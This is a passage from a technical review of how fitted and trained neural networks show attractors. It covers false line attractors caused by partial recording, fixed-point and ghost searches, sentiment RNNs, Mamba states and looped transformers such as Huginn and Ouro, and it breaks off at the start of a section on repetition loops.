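| 10 | 0.72 | 3.5τ |
| 100 | 0.91 | 11τ |
| 10,000 | 0.991 | 113τ |

The last unit of a long chain really does change slowly, because it adds up noise that entered at many earlier points. The fit's only error is in the mechanism it gives for this slow activity.

### Three units at the end of a long chain

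Recording a few more units doesn't solve the problem. Suppose we record the last three units of a long chain and number them backwards from the end, so that unit 2 excites unit 1, unit 3 excites unit 2, and the unrecorded unit 4 excites unit 3. Qian and colleagues show that near the end of a long chain, the covariance between units i and j is approximately c − |i − j|/2, where c = √(D/π). (This leaves out a constant factor for the strength of the noise, which cancels in A.)

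The fit gets the first two rows of A right because the inputs to units 1 and 2 were recorded. Unit 3 also receives input from unit 4, which was not recorded, so the fit for the third row has to approximate unit 4's activity from units 1, 2 and 3.

The covariances of unit 4 with units 1, 2 and 3 are c − 3/2, c − 1 and c − 1/2. Those of unit 3 with the same units are c − 1, c − 1/2 and c. Each pair differs by only 1/2, and a correction to the weights of order 1/c accounts for this difference. As the chain grows, c increases without limit and the correction vanishes, so unit 3 becomes the substitute for unit 4. The fitted third row is then (0, 0, 1), and the two matrices are:

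| Row | True weights among the three units | Fitted weights for a very long chain |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Unit 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Unit 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

Both matrices are zero below the diagonal, so their eigenvalues are the diagonal entries. The true eigenvalues are all 0, and the fitted ones are 1, 0 and 0. A single wrong entry gives the fitted model a line attractor, in which any state with equal activity in all three units persists forever.

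With a chain of 10,000 units, the largest fitted eigenvalue is about 0.99 and the other two are within 0.05 of zero, so the line attractor score is between 6 and 7. Qian and colleagues found that the two longest decay times of a 25-unit student separated rapidly once the teacher exceeded a certain size.

### Symmetric networks

The error doesn't occur in symmetric networks, where the weight from unit i to unit j equals the weight from j to i. Qian and colleagues prove that, when the penalty is negligible and the eigenvalues of such a network are ranked from largest to smallest, each fitted eigenvalue is no larger than the true eigenvalue of the same rank.

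The reason is easiest to see with one recorded unit. Its fitted connection to itself is a weighted average of the true eigenvalues, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Suppose two units excite themselves and each other with weights of 0.45. The true eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0. The slow mode has ten times the variance of the fast one, so the fitted value is (10 × 0.9 + 1 × 0)/11 = 0.82. This gives a decay time of 5.5τ instead of the true 10τ, so partial observation makes the network look less persistent than it is.

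A symmetric line attractor is therefore recognizable in a small sample if its slow mode is spread evenly across the units. For example, if the eigenvalues are 0.999 and 0.2 and 5% of the units are recorded, Qian and colleagues' bounds imply that the largest fitted eigenvalue is at least 0.969 and the second is at most 0.2, so the score is at least 4.7.

A weaker result holds for all normal networks, whose modes are at right angles to each other. The real parts of the fitted eigenvalues stay between the smallest and largest true ones. The gaps between them can change, though, so a score based on a gap could still be wrong. Training doesn't usually make a network's weights symmetric or normal, so we can't assume either result applies to trained models.

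### False planes and false limit cycles

Qian and colleagues also studied low-rank networks, where the effect doesn't require a long chain. In these networks B = MNᵀ, where M and N have r columns each. The weights project activity onto the columns of N and send the result along the columns of M. If every column of M is orthogonal to every column of N, the weights map their own output to zero. All the eigenvalues of B are then 0, and a signal passes through the weights once and fades.

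If the weights are strong, r of the fitted eigenvalues still approach 1, which gives a false attractor with r dimensions (a line for r = 1, a plane for r = 2, and a hyperplane in general). The chain of two units is a network of this type with r = 1. If we raise its weight from 1 to 10, the fitted connection of unit 1 to itself rises from 0.33 to 0.98, and the fitted decay time becomes 51τ. In this small example, a comparison over longer delays would reveal the error, because the correlation between unit 1's activity now and 3τ later is 0.94 in the fitted model but 0.20 in the true network.

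Qian and colleagues simulated teacher networks with 500 units, recorded 5% of the units for 300τ, and trained student networks to reproduce the recorded activity. The student of the rank-2 teacher had one eigenvalue near 1, which gave it a false line attractor, and the student of the rank-3 teacher had two, which gave it a false plane attractor. Both students still reproduced the recorded activity almost perfectly. With unlimited recording time, they would have had two and three eigenvalues near 1, respectively.

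Nonlinear networks can also produce false limit cycles. Qian and colleagues passed each unit's activity through tanh before multiplying it by the weights. In such a network, an eigenvalue with a real part above 1 makes the resting state unstable. Fitting never gave the linear students such an eigenvalue, because their activity would have grown without limit. In the nonlinear network, tanh stops that growth.

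One teacher had rank 2 and nonzero eigenvalues of 0.5 + 0.5i and 0.5 − 0.5i. Near rest, its activity rotates but shrinks to about 0.2% of its size within one turn. Qian and colleagues fitted students using the least-squares estimate above, backpropagation through time, FORCE (which adjusts the weights step by step while the network runs), and CORNN (the method of Dinc and colleagues). They recorded 5% of the units for CORNN and 10% for the others. They report false limit cycles across these methods.

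Adding hidden units to represent the unrecorded ones didn't solve the problem. Qian and colleagues added 200 such units to a student fitted to 10% of a 500-unit teacher, and the student still overestimated the eigenvalues. With a different type of teacher, of rank 3, some students had stable fixed points that the teacher lacked, and others missed some of the teacher's fixed points.

These simulations show that the error can occur, but Qian and colleagues describe them as proofs of concept and make no claim about how often it does. Recording few units doesn't always cause the error, as the symmetric line attractor shows. Whether it does depends on how the teacher produces its slow activity, which is usually what we want to find out.

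Even a complete record can mislead if the fitted model is too small. Researchers commonly choose the smallest number of hidden variables that explains most of the variance. For the 500-link chain, Qian and colleagues found that this procedure would select at most two, which is too few to represent a long chain.

### Would a longer history help?

In principle, past values of the recorded units can replace the missing units. In the chain of two, unit 2's activity is τ dz₁/dt + z₁, apart from noise, so two closely spaced readings of unit 1 are enough to estimate it. For a long chain, we would have to repeat this step for every missing unit, and each repetition amplifies the noise.

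Qian and colleagues tried delay embedding on the two integrators, with 5, 10 or 20 delays spaced 0.05τ to 0.2τ apart. They plotted the first two principal components of the delay vectors, and the plots did not appear to distinguish the circuits. The test was limited because the longest history covered only about 4τ and two components may not show every difference. Qian and colleagues left a more detailed study for later.

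Both circuits add up the same input, so their recorded activity can follow similar paths. A delay embedding of those paths doesn't show how either circuit would respond to a perturbation.

### Accurate models with the wrong mechanism

Three studies from 2026 examine when a fitted model recovers a known mechanism. Missing units can't have caused the errors in the first study, because the models had access to every unit they had to predict.

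In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) used a simulated zebrafish that responds to moving patterns. They recorded all 36 units of the circuit they wanted to model, along with the signals from the retina and the fish's swimming state. A language model then wrote and revised hundreds of candidate programs, and an automated search kept those that predicted the activity best.

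The best program's average error was almost ten times smaller than that of standard forecasting methods. However, it connected units within a group that has no internal connections in the true circuit, so it used memory in place of visual input. After a strong push it oscillated, and its activity decayed at the wrong rates. It also predicted poorly when the fish saw a type of motion absent from the training data.

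Lueckmann and colleagues then repeated the search with information about the circuit's organization, including which connections exist but not their strengths. This reduced the error in the effective connections more than 30-fold and the error in the response to a push more than 5-fold.

They also ran the true circuit without its visual input. Its activity decayed to rest, so it predicted the record worse than assuming that activity stays at its recent average. If we leave the input out of the record, choosing a model by its prediction error can therefore favour one that holds its activity over the true circuit.

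Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) asked in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* whether a model that recovers hidden variables also recovers how they change. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations describe a nerve cell's voltage with three hidden "gates" that control the flow of ions. Zang and colleagues trained models on simulated current and voltage alone, then fitted a decoder to read the gates from each model's hidden state and the voltage.

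When the experimenter controlled the voltage, the fastest gate could be decoded with an R² above 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. But the models' rate of change for the same gate, at the same points, had an average R² of only 0.11 to 0.30, depending on the number of hidden variables. S4D, a state-space sequence model, showed a similar gap, with 0.99 for the gate and 0.41 for its rate of change.

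The voltage alone already gave an R² of 0.976, which makes the decoding score less impressive. Zang and colleagues also checked that their test could detect correct dynamics by applying it to the true equations in transformed coordinates, where the rate of change scored at least 0.97.

Part of the explanation is that fast variables magnify small errors. If a gate has a time constant of 0.1 milliseconds, an error of 0.01 in its value contributes an error of 0.1 per millisecond to its rate of change. Zang and colleagues did not look for false attractors, but an accurate decoder isn't enough to establish stability, because stability depends on how the rates of change vary with the state.

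### Fitting models to disturbed activity

Disturbances can provide the missing information. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues, 2026) simulates three two-variable systems that represent rival theories of decision-making: one with a single stable fixed point, one with a line attractor, and one with two stable fixed points. Such systems can produce indistinguishable activity when nothing disturbs them.

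The disturbances were "hard" interventions, which set a hidden variable from outside and so remove its dependence on the past. Tolle and colleagues fitted linear and nonlinear models to 40 runs of each system, with an intervention every 1.3 seconds on average. The nonlinear model recovered the qualitative dynamics of all three systems in the best of ten training runs. The linear model merged the two stable fixed points into one.

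For the system with two fixed points, the accuracy of the recovered hidden trajectories also depended on the number of interventions. It was near chance with none and close to perfect with about 600. Varying the strength of the interventions helped more than varying their timing. The usual test measures how well the model reconstructs the record, and its scores were nearly perfect even when recovery failed. Starting the model from one estimated state and having it predict the rest of the run unaided was a better test.

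The guarantees proved by Tolle and colleagues assume that the recorded quantities determine the hidden state at each moment, apart from noise in the readings. Recording only a few units at the end of a long chain doesn't meet this condition, because many different states of the earlier units are consistent with the same readings. Interventions would probably help in this case too, but these simulations did not include it.

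### What carries over to artificial networks

The least-squares derivation also applies to artificial networks whose dynamics are approximately linear. One-way connections are also common in artificial networks, such as those from lower to higher layers and from earlier to later tokens when a transformer reads text.

Suppose a transformer attends only to its last 1,000 tokens, and one of its units equals the average of some random property of those tokens. The window is a feedforward chain in which each step moves every token one place along and drops the oldest. Changing one token therefore has a constant effect on the unit for exactly 1,000 steps and then no effect. In a record of 100 steps, this constant effect would look like a line attractor. A one-step linear fit to a long record would instead suggest gradual decay, with an eigenvalue of 0.999 and a decay time of about 1,000 steps,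 because successive values of the unit share 999 of their 1,000 terms and so have a correlation of 0.999.

In closed-loop generation, real feedback exists alongside these one-way paths. A few recorded units may not show which of the two sustains a pattern.

With an artificial network, we can save the full state and measure how misleading a partial record is. We fit models to 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the units, then compare their eigenvalues with those of the full network's Jacobian. In the chain of two, the largest fitted eigenvalue falls from 0.33 to 0 when we add the missing unit. In the symmetric pair, it rises from 0.82 to 0.9. A slow eigenvalue that shrinks as we add units therefore suggests that the attractor may be an artifact of partial recording, though these linear examples don't prove that this test works for every network.

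Even the eigenvalues of the full Jacobian can be very sensitive to small errors. Qian and colleagues point out that an error of size ε in the weights of a chain of d units can move its eigenvalues from 0 to about ε^(1/d). For 500 units and an error of 10⁻¹⁶, roughly the rounding error of a standard 64-bit number, this is 0.93. It's safer to disturb the full network and measure how long the effect lasts and whether the activity returns. Hard interventions, which set a unit to a chosen value, are also easy in software, though difficult in a brain.

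None of these four studies used recordings from a trained language model or a looped transformer, so we can't infer from them how often a fit to 5% of such a model's units would produce a false attractor. We also can't infer whether a calibration on one model would hold for another whose full state we can't save.

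## What have analyses of the full state found in recurrent and looped models?

With a model's weights and full state, we can examine its real update rule instead of fitting a substitute model. This removes the false attractors that unrecorded units cause. We still have to distinguish activity that has stopped from activity that is changing very slowly, and several published results depend on how the researchers did this.

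### Searching for fixed points

Most searches follow a method that Sussillo and Barak introduced in 2013. We hold the input x constant and look for states h that minimize

q(h) = ½‖F(h, x) − h‖²

The difference F(h, x) − h is the step the network would take from h, so q is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. We minimize q starting from each of many states that the network visited during its task. Wherever a search ends, we compute the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, which show whether the point attracts nearby activity and whether that activity rotates.

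Because q doesn't depend on stability, the search also finds fixed points where the network would never settle. The tanh network with the four-state cycle has one at the origin, from which its activity spirals outwards. The search doesn't find the cycle, since the network keeps moving along it. To find it, we would replace F with four successive applications of F. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) looks for the fixed points behind two rhythms by starting near the network's average activity during each. For the four-state cycle, that average is exactly the origin.

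A recurrent network's fixed points depend on its input. For example, the leaky unit r′ = 0.5r + u has a fixed point at 2u when u is constant. *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning* (2021) therefore defines fixed points for a given input. It also distinguishes "reachable" attractors, which the network gets to from a given starting state under a given set of input sequences. A model would never get stuck in an attractor that no prompt leads to.

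A search can also miss fixed points. Pals and colleagues tested an approximate search on a network with 17 known fixed points. It generally didn't find all of them when given the same amount of computation as their exact method.

### Slow points and ghosts

A numerical search rarely reaches q = 0, so we must choose a threshold below which a point counts as fixed. Published thresholds range from 10⁻¹⁵, which *JEDI* (2026) uses for a simulated memory task, to 0.007 in *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts* (2023). They aren't directly comparable, because some studies leave out the factor ½, some average over units, and the size of the activity differs between studies.

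The slow transient from earlier shows what a loose threshold can do. Its two units lose 1% of their sum per step, so the only fixed point is the origin. At (2, 2) the next step is (−0.02, −0.02), which gives q = 0.0004. A threshold of 0.007 would accept this state and every other state on the diagonal up to about (8, 8), so the network would appear to have a line attractor. Continuing the search would eventually lead to the origin, but q is so flat along the diagonal that plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.05 covers only 5% of the distance in 10,000 iterations. (In *Expressive dynamics models*, the rejected points had much larger values of q than the accepted ones, so the loose threshold may have done no harm there.)

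The search can also end at a point where the network is still moving. *Ghost mechanism* (Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues, 2025) defines a slow point as a point where the speed is at a local minimum but isn't zero. A ghost is a slow point that attracts activity from every direction except the one in which the network is moving, so activity quickly converges on a single path and then moves slowly along it.

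Dinc and colleagues show that the position κ along this path approximately follows

dκ/dt = r + κ²

If r is negative, there are two fixed points, an attracting one at −√(−r) and a repelling one at √(−r). They merge at r = 0. If r is positive, there are no fixed points, the speed at κ = 0 is r, and activity that starts there escapes after about π/(2√r). For r = 0.0001 this is about 157 time units, and dividing r by 100 makes it ten times longer.

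Linearizing around a ghost makes it look like a line attractor, because the derivative of r + κ² at κ = 0 is zero, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of exactly 1 in the one-step matrix. A threshold on q may not rule out ghosts either. With r = 0.0001, q is 5 × 10⁻⁹, which many searches would accept. Even the threshold of 10⁻¹⁵ in *JEDI*, which applies to the squared step without the ½, would admit a ghost that holds activity for about 8,800 time units.

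Pushing the activity along the path distinguishes a line attractor from a ghost. On a line attractor, the activity stays wherever we push it. At the ghost with r = 0.0001, pushing κ from 0 back to −0.05 lengthens the stay from 157 time units to 294, and pushing it forward to 0.05 shortens the stay to 20.

The distinction between slow and fixed points doesn't matter for some purposes. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) deliberately collects both. It requires only that the leftover step be much smaller than the change the Jacobian predicts for nearby activity, so that the linear approximation is good. This is enough to explain how a network processes a sentence, but not to show that its activity would stay in one place forever.

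Ghosts can also be useful for producing delays. Dinc and colleagues trained the one-dimensional model to switch its output after a delay T, which requires r to be roughly proportional to 1/T². For T = 100, the escape formula gives r ≈ 0.00025. Lowering r by only 0.0003 would make it negative, and activity starting at κ = 0 would then settle at the attracting fixed point and never switch. Dinc and colleagues find that training can cause this failure when the learning rate is above a critical value, because an update can push a network into a region where the gradients vanish and it keeps giving the same confident wrong answer. According to *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025), the critical rate for this model falls in proportion to 1/T⁴.

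A slow change elsewhere in the system can also destroy a fixed point. *Attractor metadynamics in terms of target points in slow-fast systems* (2016) calls what remains an attractor ruin, which attracts activity for a while but isn't stable. A transformer's repetition loop could likewise be stable for a given mix of prompt and repeated text in the context, then lose its stability as the context grows.

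### A line attractor in sentiment networks

The best-known early result on language came from networks that classified reviews as positive or negative. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained four kinds of recurrent network on three collections of reviews, including LSTMs and GRUs, the standard recurrent designs before transformers.

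One analysis of recurrent networks found about 500 approximate fixed points for each kind of network. These were states where, with no input, the squared change in one step, averaged over units, was below 10⁻⁸. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, these points lay along a curve. Words like "amazing" moved the state towards one end, words like "horrible" moved it towards the other, and neutral words barely moved it. The curve was aligned with the weights that produced the network's sentiment prediction.

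The Jacobians explain how the network keeps a running total. After k further words, the linear approximation to the effect of a word x is

Σ λₐᵏ · rₐ · (ℓₐᵀ · J_inp · x)

where J_inp converts the word into a change in the state. The left eigenvector ℓₐ measures how much of this change enters mode a, λₐ determines how much of it survives each step, and the right eigenvector rₐ is the direction in which it appears. In the LSTM, the right eigenvector of the slowest mode pointed along the curve at every fixed point the researchers displayed, and positive and negative words entered this mode with opposite signs.

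The slowest mode had a decay time of about 1,000 words, and the next two about 100. By the end of an average Yelp review, which has about 175 words, the slowest mode keeps 84% of the first word's effect and the next two keep 17%. In this report's terms, the slowest mode is a slow transient that outlasts the task. Because this mode does eventually decay, Maheswaranathan and colleagues call the line attractor approximate.

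They also started the network from states seen during testing and gave it no input. Its state almost stopped changing within a few steps, as we would expect if activity off the curve is pulled back towards it. A real review never provides zero input, but the average word vector was almost zero, and linearizing around it gave the same results. Together with the eigenvalues, this is much stronger evidence for a line attractor than a long-lasting signal alone. However, the networks were small and had one simple task, in which they should hold a verdict steady until the next informative word.

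### State-space models beyond their training length

State-space models such as Mamba also have a state of fixed size, but the main finding is that on long texts this state keeps changing when it should have levelled off. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) tracked the state of a 130-million-parameter Mamba-2 model. The state's norm (its overall magnitude) grew with the length of the text, and beyond the training length the states were distributed differently from those seen in training. This change came from particular layers and heads.

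Only some parts of the state would cause trouble, because entries approach their final values at different rates. Suppose one memory entry follows h′ = αh + 1, where the 1 represents its average input, and training texts have 8,000 tokens. With α = 0.999, the entry reaches 99.97% of its final value during training. With α = 0.9999, it reaches only 55%, and it needs about 30,000 tokens to reach 95%. On texts longer than 8,000 tokens, the later layers therefore receive values that did not occur in training, even though the entry is only approaching a stable fixed point.

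This failure is sometimes called state collapse, even though Mamba-2's state grows in magnitude. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) attributes it to oversized states, which leave Mamba-2 unable to forget. The paper also cites earlier work in which Mamba struggled to copy from its context unless its state size grew in proportion to the context length.

The size of the activity is probably not the cause in itself. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* tests State Passing, a training method in which the model starts a text from the state left by another text. Models trained this way handled longer texts, even though the norm of their state was higher at almost every position. They had presumably learned to use such states. The two explanations are compatible, since a model that can't forget keeps moving into states that training didn't cover.

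Neither study shows that the state becomes stuck. In both, the models are reading text, so their state also depends on new input at every step. To look for an attractor, we would have to hold the input fixed, or repeat it, and check whether different starting states converge.

### Two looped transformers with different dynamics

Looped transformers allow a more direct test, because each pass applies the same rule. Most of the evidence concerns two models. Huginn-0125, the 3.5-billion-parameter model from *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, loops a core of four layers and receives the encoded text again at every pass (input injection). Ouro-1.4B loops all 24 of its layers and receives the text only at the start. Training used about 32 passes for Huginn and four for Ouro.

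*Lyapunov Spectral Analysis of Loop Transformer Dynamics*, presented at ICML in 2026, measures the full set of Lyapunov exponents over the passes. The usual method for calculating several exponents tracks one small perturbation for each. After every pass, it makes the perturbations perpendicular again so that they don't all line up with the fastest-growing direction. Each exponent is the average logarithm of its perturbation's growth factor per pass.

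In Huginn, differences shrank in every dimension, so all the exponents were negative. Ouro's largest exponent was slightly positive, which makes it mildly chaotic and rules out convergence over the passes measured. Huginn became stable early in training and stayed stable, judging by the largest exponent at each of eight checkpoints.

In both models, some parts of the loop strongly enlarge differences while others strongly shrink them, and the effects almost cancel out. This happens across 25 components in Ouro, but in Huginn only in the adapter that injects the text and the first layer of the core. A small change to either could therefore alter the balance, although the checkpoints suggest that ordinary training doesn't.

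*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* finds the same division with a different method. It ran four looped models for 128 passes on 256 school mathematics problems and measured the distance from each earlier state to the last one. Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model retrofitted with a loop came close to their final states very quickly, while Ouro kept drifting. The distance must reach zero at pass 128 for any model, so the evidence for convergence is how early it fell.

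Other results on Ouro seem to conflict with this. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) finds that Ouro's convergence is mostly complete by the third pass, with some variation between tasks. But this analysis tracks what the model is about to predict and which concepts its activity encodes, and a state can keep changing with little effect on either. Four passes are also too few to show what would happen over 128.

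The same study finds that Ouro's loops destroy and rebuild a concept at each pass. In Huginn, a concept that appears by the second or third pass remains readable through all sixteen passes examined, but it persists because of the injected text, which is a constant input, and not because of the recurrent state. In a fitted model, this persistence could look like a line attractor.

### Why similar states don't prove convergence

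Many studies judge convergence by comparing each state with the one before it. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counts a token in Huginn as converged when its hidden state changes by less than 2% of its length in one pass. The abstract of *Lyapunov Spectral Analysis* objects that measures of similarity can't distinguish slow convergence, marginal stability and chaos. (Marginal stability means that small differences neither grow nor shrink.)

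A state of two numbers is enough to show this. The first number stays at 100 unless pushed away, and then it halves its distance to 100 at every step. The second number, y, lies between 0 and 1 and follows one of three rules.

| Rule for y | Behaviour | Largest Lyapunov exponent | Largest change in one step, relative to the state's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| y′ = 0.99y | Slow convergence | −0.01 | 0.01% |
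| y′ = 1 − y | Alternates between two values, and a push moves it to a different pair | 0 | 1% |
| y′ = 4y(1 − y) | Chaos | 0.69 | 1% |

All three systems would pass the 2% test, and the cosine similarity between successive states is always above 0.9999, because the large constant part of the state hides how y behaves. Finding the exponent requires comparing two trajectories that start close together, but this similarity is computed from a single trajectory.

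A downward trend in the changes doesn't show that a model will settle either. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, the differences between Ouro's successive states kept shrinking and reached a low level, but Ouro never settled. This can happen even in one dimension. If a state moves in the same direction by steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the steps shrink towards zero, but the total distance grows without limit.

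The same study found another weakness of cosine similarity in untrained models without input injection. Their state grew at every pass, so each new contribution became relatively small and the state's direction hardly changed. The researchers call this an "illusion of convergence".

Even when a state converges, the size of the latest step doesn't determine how far it still has to go. If each step is λ times as long as the one before and points in the same direction, the remaining distance is λ/(1 − λ) times the latest step. After a step of 2%, the remaining distance is 2% for λ = 0.5, 18% for λ = 0.9, and 198% for λ = 0.99.

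*Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that the relative change per pass in Huginn's cached keys fell from 0.54 at the start to 0.044 between passes 16 and 17, and finally to 0.014. If the last value is for pass 32 and the decline was steady, λ is about 0.93, and further passes could still move the keys by up to 18% of their length. *Looped Latent Attention* (2026) finds that the cached values converge more slowly than the keys, so a record of the keys alone would make Huginn appear to have settled before it has.

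*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* finds that later tokens in Huginn can meet the 2% criterion before earlier ones. But later tokens attend to earlier ones, so if an earlier token is still changing, a later one can be exactly at rest only if none of those changes affects it. The study therefore defines the state as the hidden states of all tokens together with the cache, and a fixed point of the model requires all of it to stop changing.

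Lyapunov exponents can also mislead, because we can only average over a limited number of passes. The non-normal network from earlier, a′ = 0.5a + 10b and b′ = 0.5b, has a long-run exponent of −0.69. But if we increase unit b by 1, unit a is still above 1 after seven steps, so an estimate from those seven steps would be positive. Any claim that Ouro is chaotic therefore requires running it for much longer than such temporary growth lasts. That is far more than the four passes used in training, so the result doesn't show that Ouro behaves chaotically in normal use.

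*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) describes a related problem in a language model that receives a continuous version of its own output as input. Averaging the logarithms of the largest possible stretch at each step is easier than calculating the exponent, but it gives only an upper bound. This bound assumes the worst case at every step, and it was positive whether the model was periodic or chaotic. In the non-normal example, the bound would be 2.3, while the exponent is −0.69. The study classifies behaviour as chaotic only if the exponent itself is positive and no period can be found, and notes that growing differences alone don't make an attractor chaotic.

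### Cyclic fixed points and orbits

The two main studies of Huginn's states both describe repeating paths, but of different kinds. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, the repetition occurs within each pass. Suppose a loop has two layers, one that adds 3 and one that halves the result. A state of 3 becomes 6 after the first layer and 3 again after the second. We see 3, 6, 3, 6 and so on if we record after every layer, but a fixed point if we record once per pass.

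The study proves that this holds in general. Once a full pass through the loop returns a state unchanged, each layer's output is a fixed point of the loop when the loop is treated as starting just after that layer. These fixed points usually differ between layers, so the activity in a settled loop follows the same closed path on every pass. Attention patterns must then also stop changing from one pass to the next.

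The orbits in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* are paths of the state recorded once per pass, so these tokens haven't reached a fixed point of the loop. In the paper's selected examples, orbits appeared on the token "3" in a mathematics problem about a three-egg omelette, and often on words such as "makes" and "thinks". In another selected prompt, the token "wrong" drifted in one direction, which the researchers suggest the model could use to count its passes.

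*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* later counted such cases across every token in GSM8K, the same mathematics test set. The counts depended on the system prompt, the instructions placed before the question. The original researchers made their orbit plots with a long prompt that described Huginn as a careful, thoughtful assistant.

| System prompt | Tokens without a fixed point | Questions with at least one such token |
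|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 0.76% |
| Short mathematics prompt | 0.01% | 0.45% |
| Long description of an assistant | 0.14% | 2.81% |
| Padding tokens in place of the long description | 0.05% | 0.83% |

So the two studies are consistent. Orbits exist but are rare, and the original plots came from a prompt that makes them more common. The prompt's length explains only part of this effect, because the same number of padding tokens produced fewer orbits.

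The researchers chose their detector's settings by eye and warn that the absolute percentages vary with these settings. The detector first checks for a fixed point, and accepts one if at least 90% of the states have a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more with the final state, which allows an angle of up to 18 degrees. A small orbit that never decays would therefore count as a fixed point, so true orbits could be more common than the table shows.

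It is also unclear whether the orbits last. They might be slowly decaying spirals, as *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* suggests, and 128 passes may not be enough to tell. Measuring Lyapunov exponents for these tokens would help. If a state moves round a closed curve without ever exactly repeating, its largest exponent is typically zero, because two states at different points on the curve neither approach nor separate on average. For a decaying spiral, the largest exponent is negative. An attracting cycle that exactly repeats a few states also has only negative exponents, but we could recognize it by its period. The finding that Huginn converges in every dimension doesn't settle the question, because orbits are so rare that a sample of ordinary tokens might contain none.

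### What makes a loop settle

Input injection seems to be an important reason why some looped models settle. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* writes one pass as

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·e + R

where e is the encoded text and R contains the nonlinear part. Without injection, A is the identity matrix, so the linear part preserves every difference between states. With injection, a learned matrix mixes the state with the text, and at standard starting weights all the eigenvalues of A have a size below 1. After training, the largest was between 0.45 and 0.52 in three retrofitted models.

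A small A doesn't guarantee convergence, because R also affects how differences grow. The equation doesn't strictly apply to Huginn or Ouro, since both rescale the state inside the loop. In untrained 12-layer models, injection produced stable fixed points with most arrangements of the rescaling steps, but not with Ouro's. No arrangement was stable without injection.

In a further experiment, the researchers varied the stability directly by training small Parcae models with a single number ρ in place of the matrix A. They used at most 16 passes during training, then ran the models for up to 128. With ρ = 0.25, the size of the state and the quality of the predictions stayed constant. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing, and the predictions got worse once the models ran for more than 16 passes. This resembles Mamba-2's problem with long texts, where the state also moves beyond the values seen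 in training.

*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* finds that the performance of looped models often peaks at some number of passes and then collapses, but that existing ways of making them stable tend to make them less effective. Its training method penalizes large eigenvalues of the Jacobian and varies the number of passes at random, to reach a stable fixed point that still gives a good answer. More stability isn't always better, because a loop that halves every difference between states at each pass would settle quickly but soon forget any intermediate result that the text doesn't supply again.

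### Layers as time steps in an ordinary transformer

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) looked for similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't loop. They treated depth as time and followed the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. They recorded all 4,096 of its units at the last token of each of 1,000 text samples, before the attention step and before the feedforward step of each of the 32 layers, which gave 64 time steps. Most units' values correlated strongly from one step to the next, and the activity grew larger and changed faster towards the last layers.

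The definition of an attractor doesn't fit layers with different weights, but such layers may still bring different states closer together. Suppose three layers halve a state's distance to 0, 10 and 20 respectively. States that start at 8 and 16 move to 4 and 8, then 7 and 9, then 13.5 and 14.5. The gap between them shrinks from 8 to 1, but neither state settles at a fixed point. For such layers, "attractor-like" can mean at most that they pull different states towards a common path.

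To test for this, Fernando and Guitchounts "teleported" the activity. They projected it onto its first two principal components, chose points on a grid in this plane, and converted each point back into a full set of activations. They then inserted each set into a chosen layer and followed it for the next 12 steps. All the tests used the same prompt.

The two published versions describe the results differently. In the full paper, activity recovered best after teleportation at layers 7, 15 and 23, and poorly at layers 0 and 31. In the conference version, activity was pulled back towards the original states at layers 0 and 7, but moved systematically to other places at later layers. Only the recovery at layer 7 appears in both. Fernando and Guitchounts describe the result as preliminary, and it needs repeating with more prompts and with distances measured in all 4,096 dimensions.

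The full set of dimensions matters because teleportation changes the activity's position in the plane and also replaces everything outside the plane with an average, which erases information specific to the prompt. The activity could return to its original position in the plane without recovering that information.

Growth of the residual stream can also look like recovery. Suppose a push of length 1 is never corrected while the state grows from length 5 to 50. The push falls from 20% of the state's length to 2%. Each layer rescales its input before using it, so the push has less and less effect on later layers, even though the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed states hasn't changed. A test for attraction should therefore report both absolute and relative distances.

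Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted each unit's activity against its rate of change. The paths made an average of 10.7 rotations over the 64 steps, compared with about zero when they shuffled the layers. The rotations show that units rise and fall about once every six steps. Any quantity that repeatedly rises and falls will circle in such a plot, because it moves right when its rate of change is positive and left when it is negative. Fernando and Guitchounts compare the paths to unstable periodic orbits, but a periodic orbit would also have to return to the same state under the same rule, which can't happen when every layer has different weights.

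## What happens inside a language model while it repeats itself?

An ordinary transformer's layers differ, but it applies the same rule each time it generates a token. So if it has attractors, we should look for them in the sequence of tokens, where repetition loops are the obvious candidates. Duan and colleagues, who published the puzzle about liars described earlier, collected tasks that often cause loops and compared the activations inside loops with those from normal reasoning.

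### How often models loop

The LoopBench benchmark has 700 tasks, 100 each of seven kinds. Three kinds are long calculations: square roots digit by digit, long division, and Newton's method for finding roots. The other four require the model to keep track of many steps: the Tower of Hanoi (moving a stack of disks between three rods), truth-teller puzzles, paths through a grid with obstacles, and puzzles about what a group of logicians can deduce. The model gets an instruction not to skip any step.

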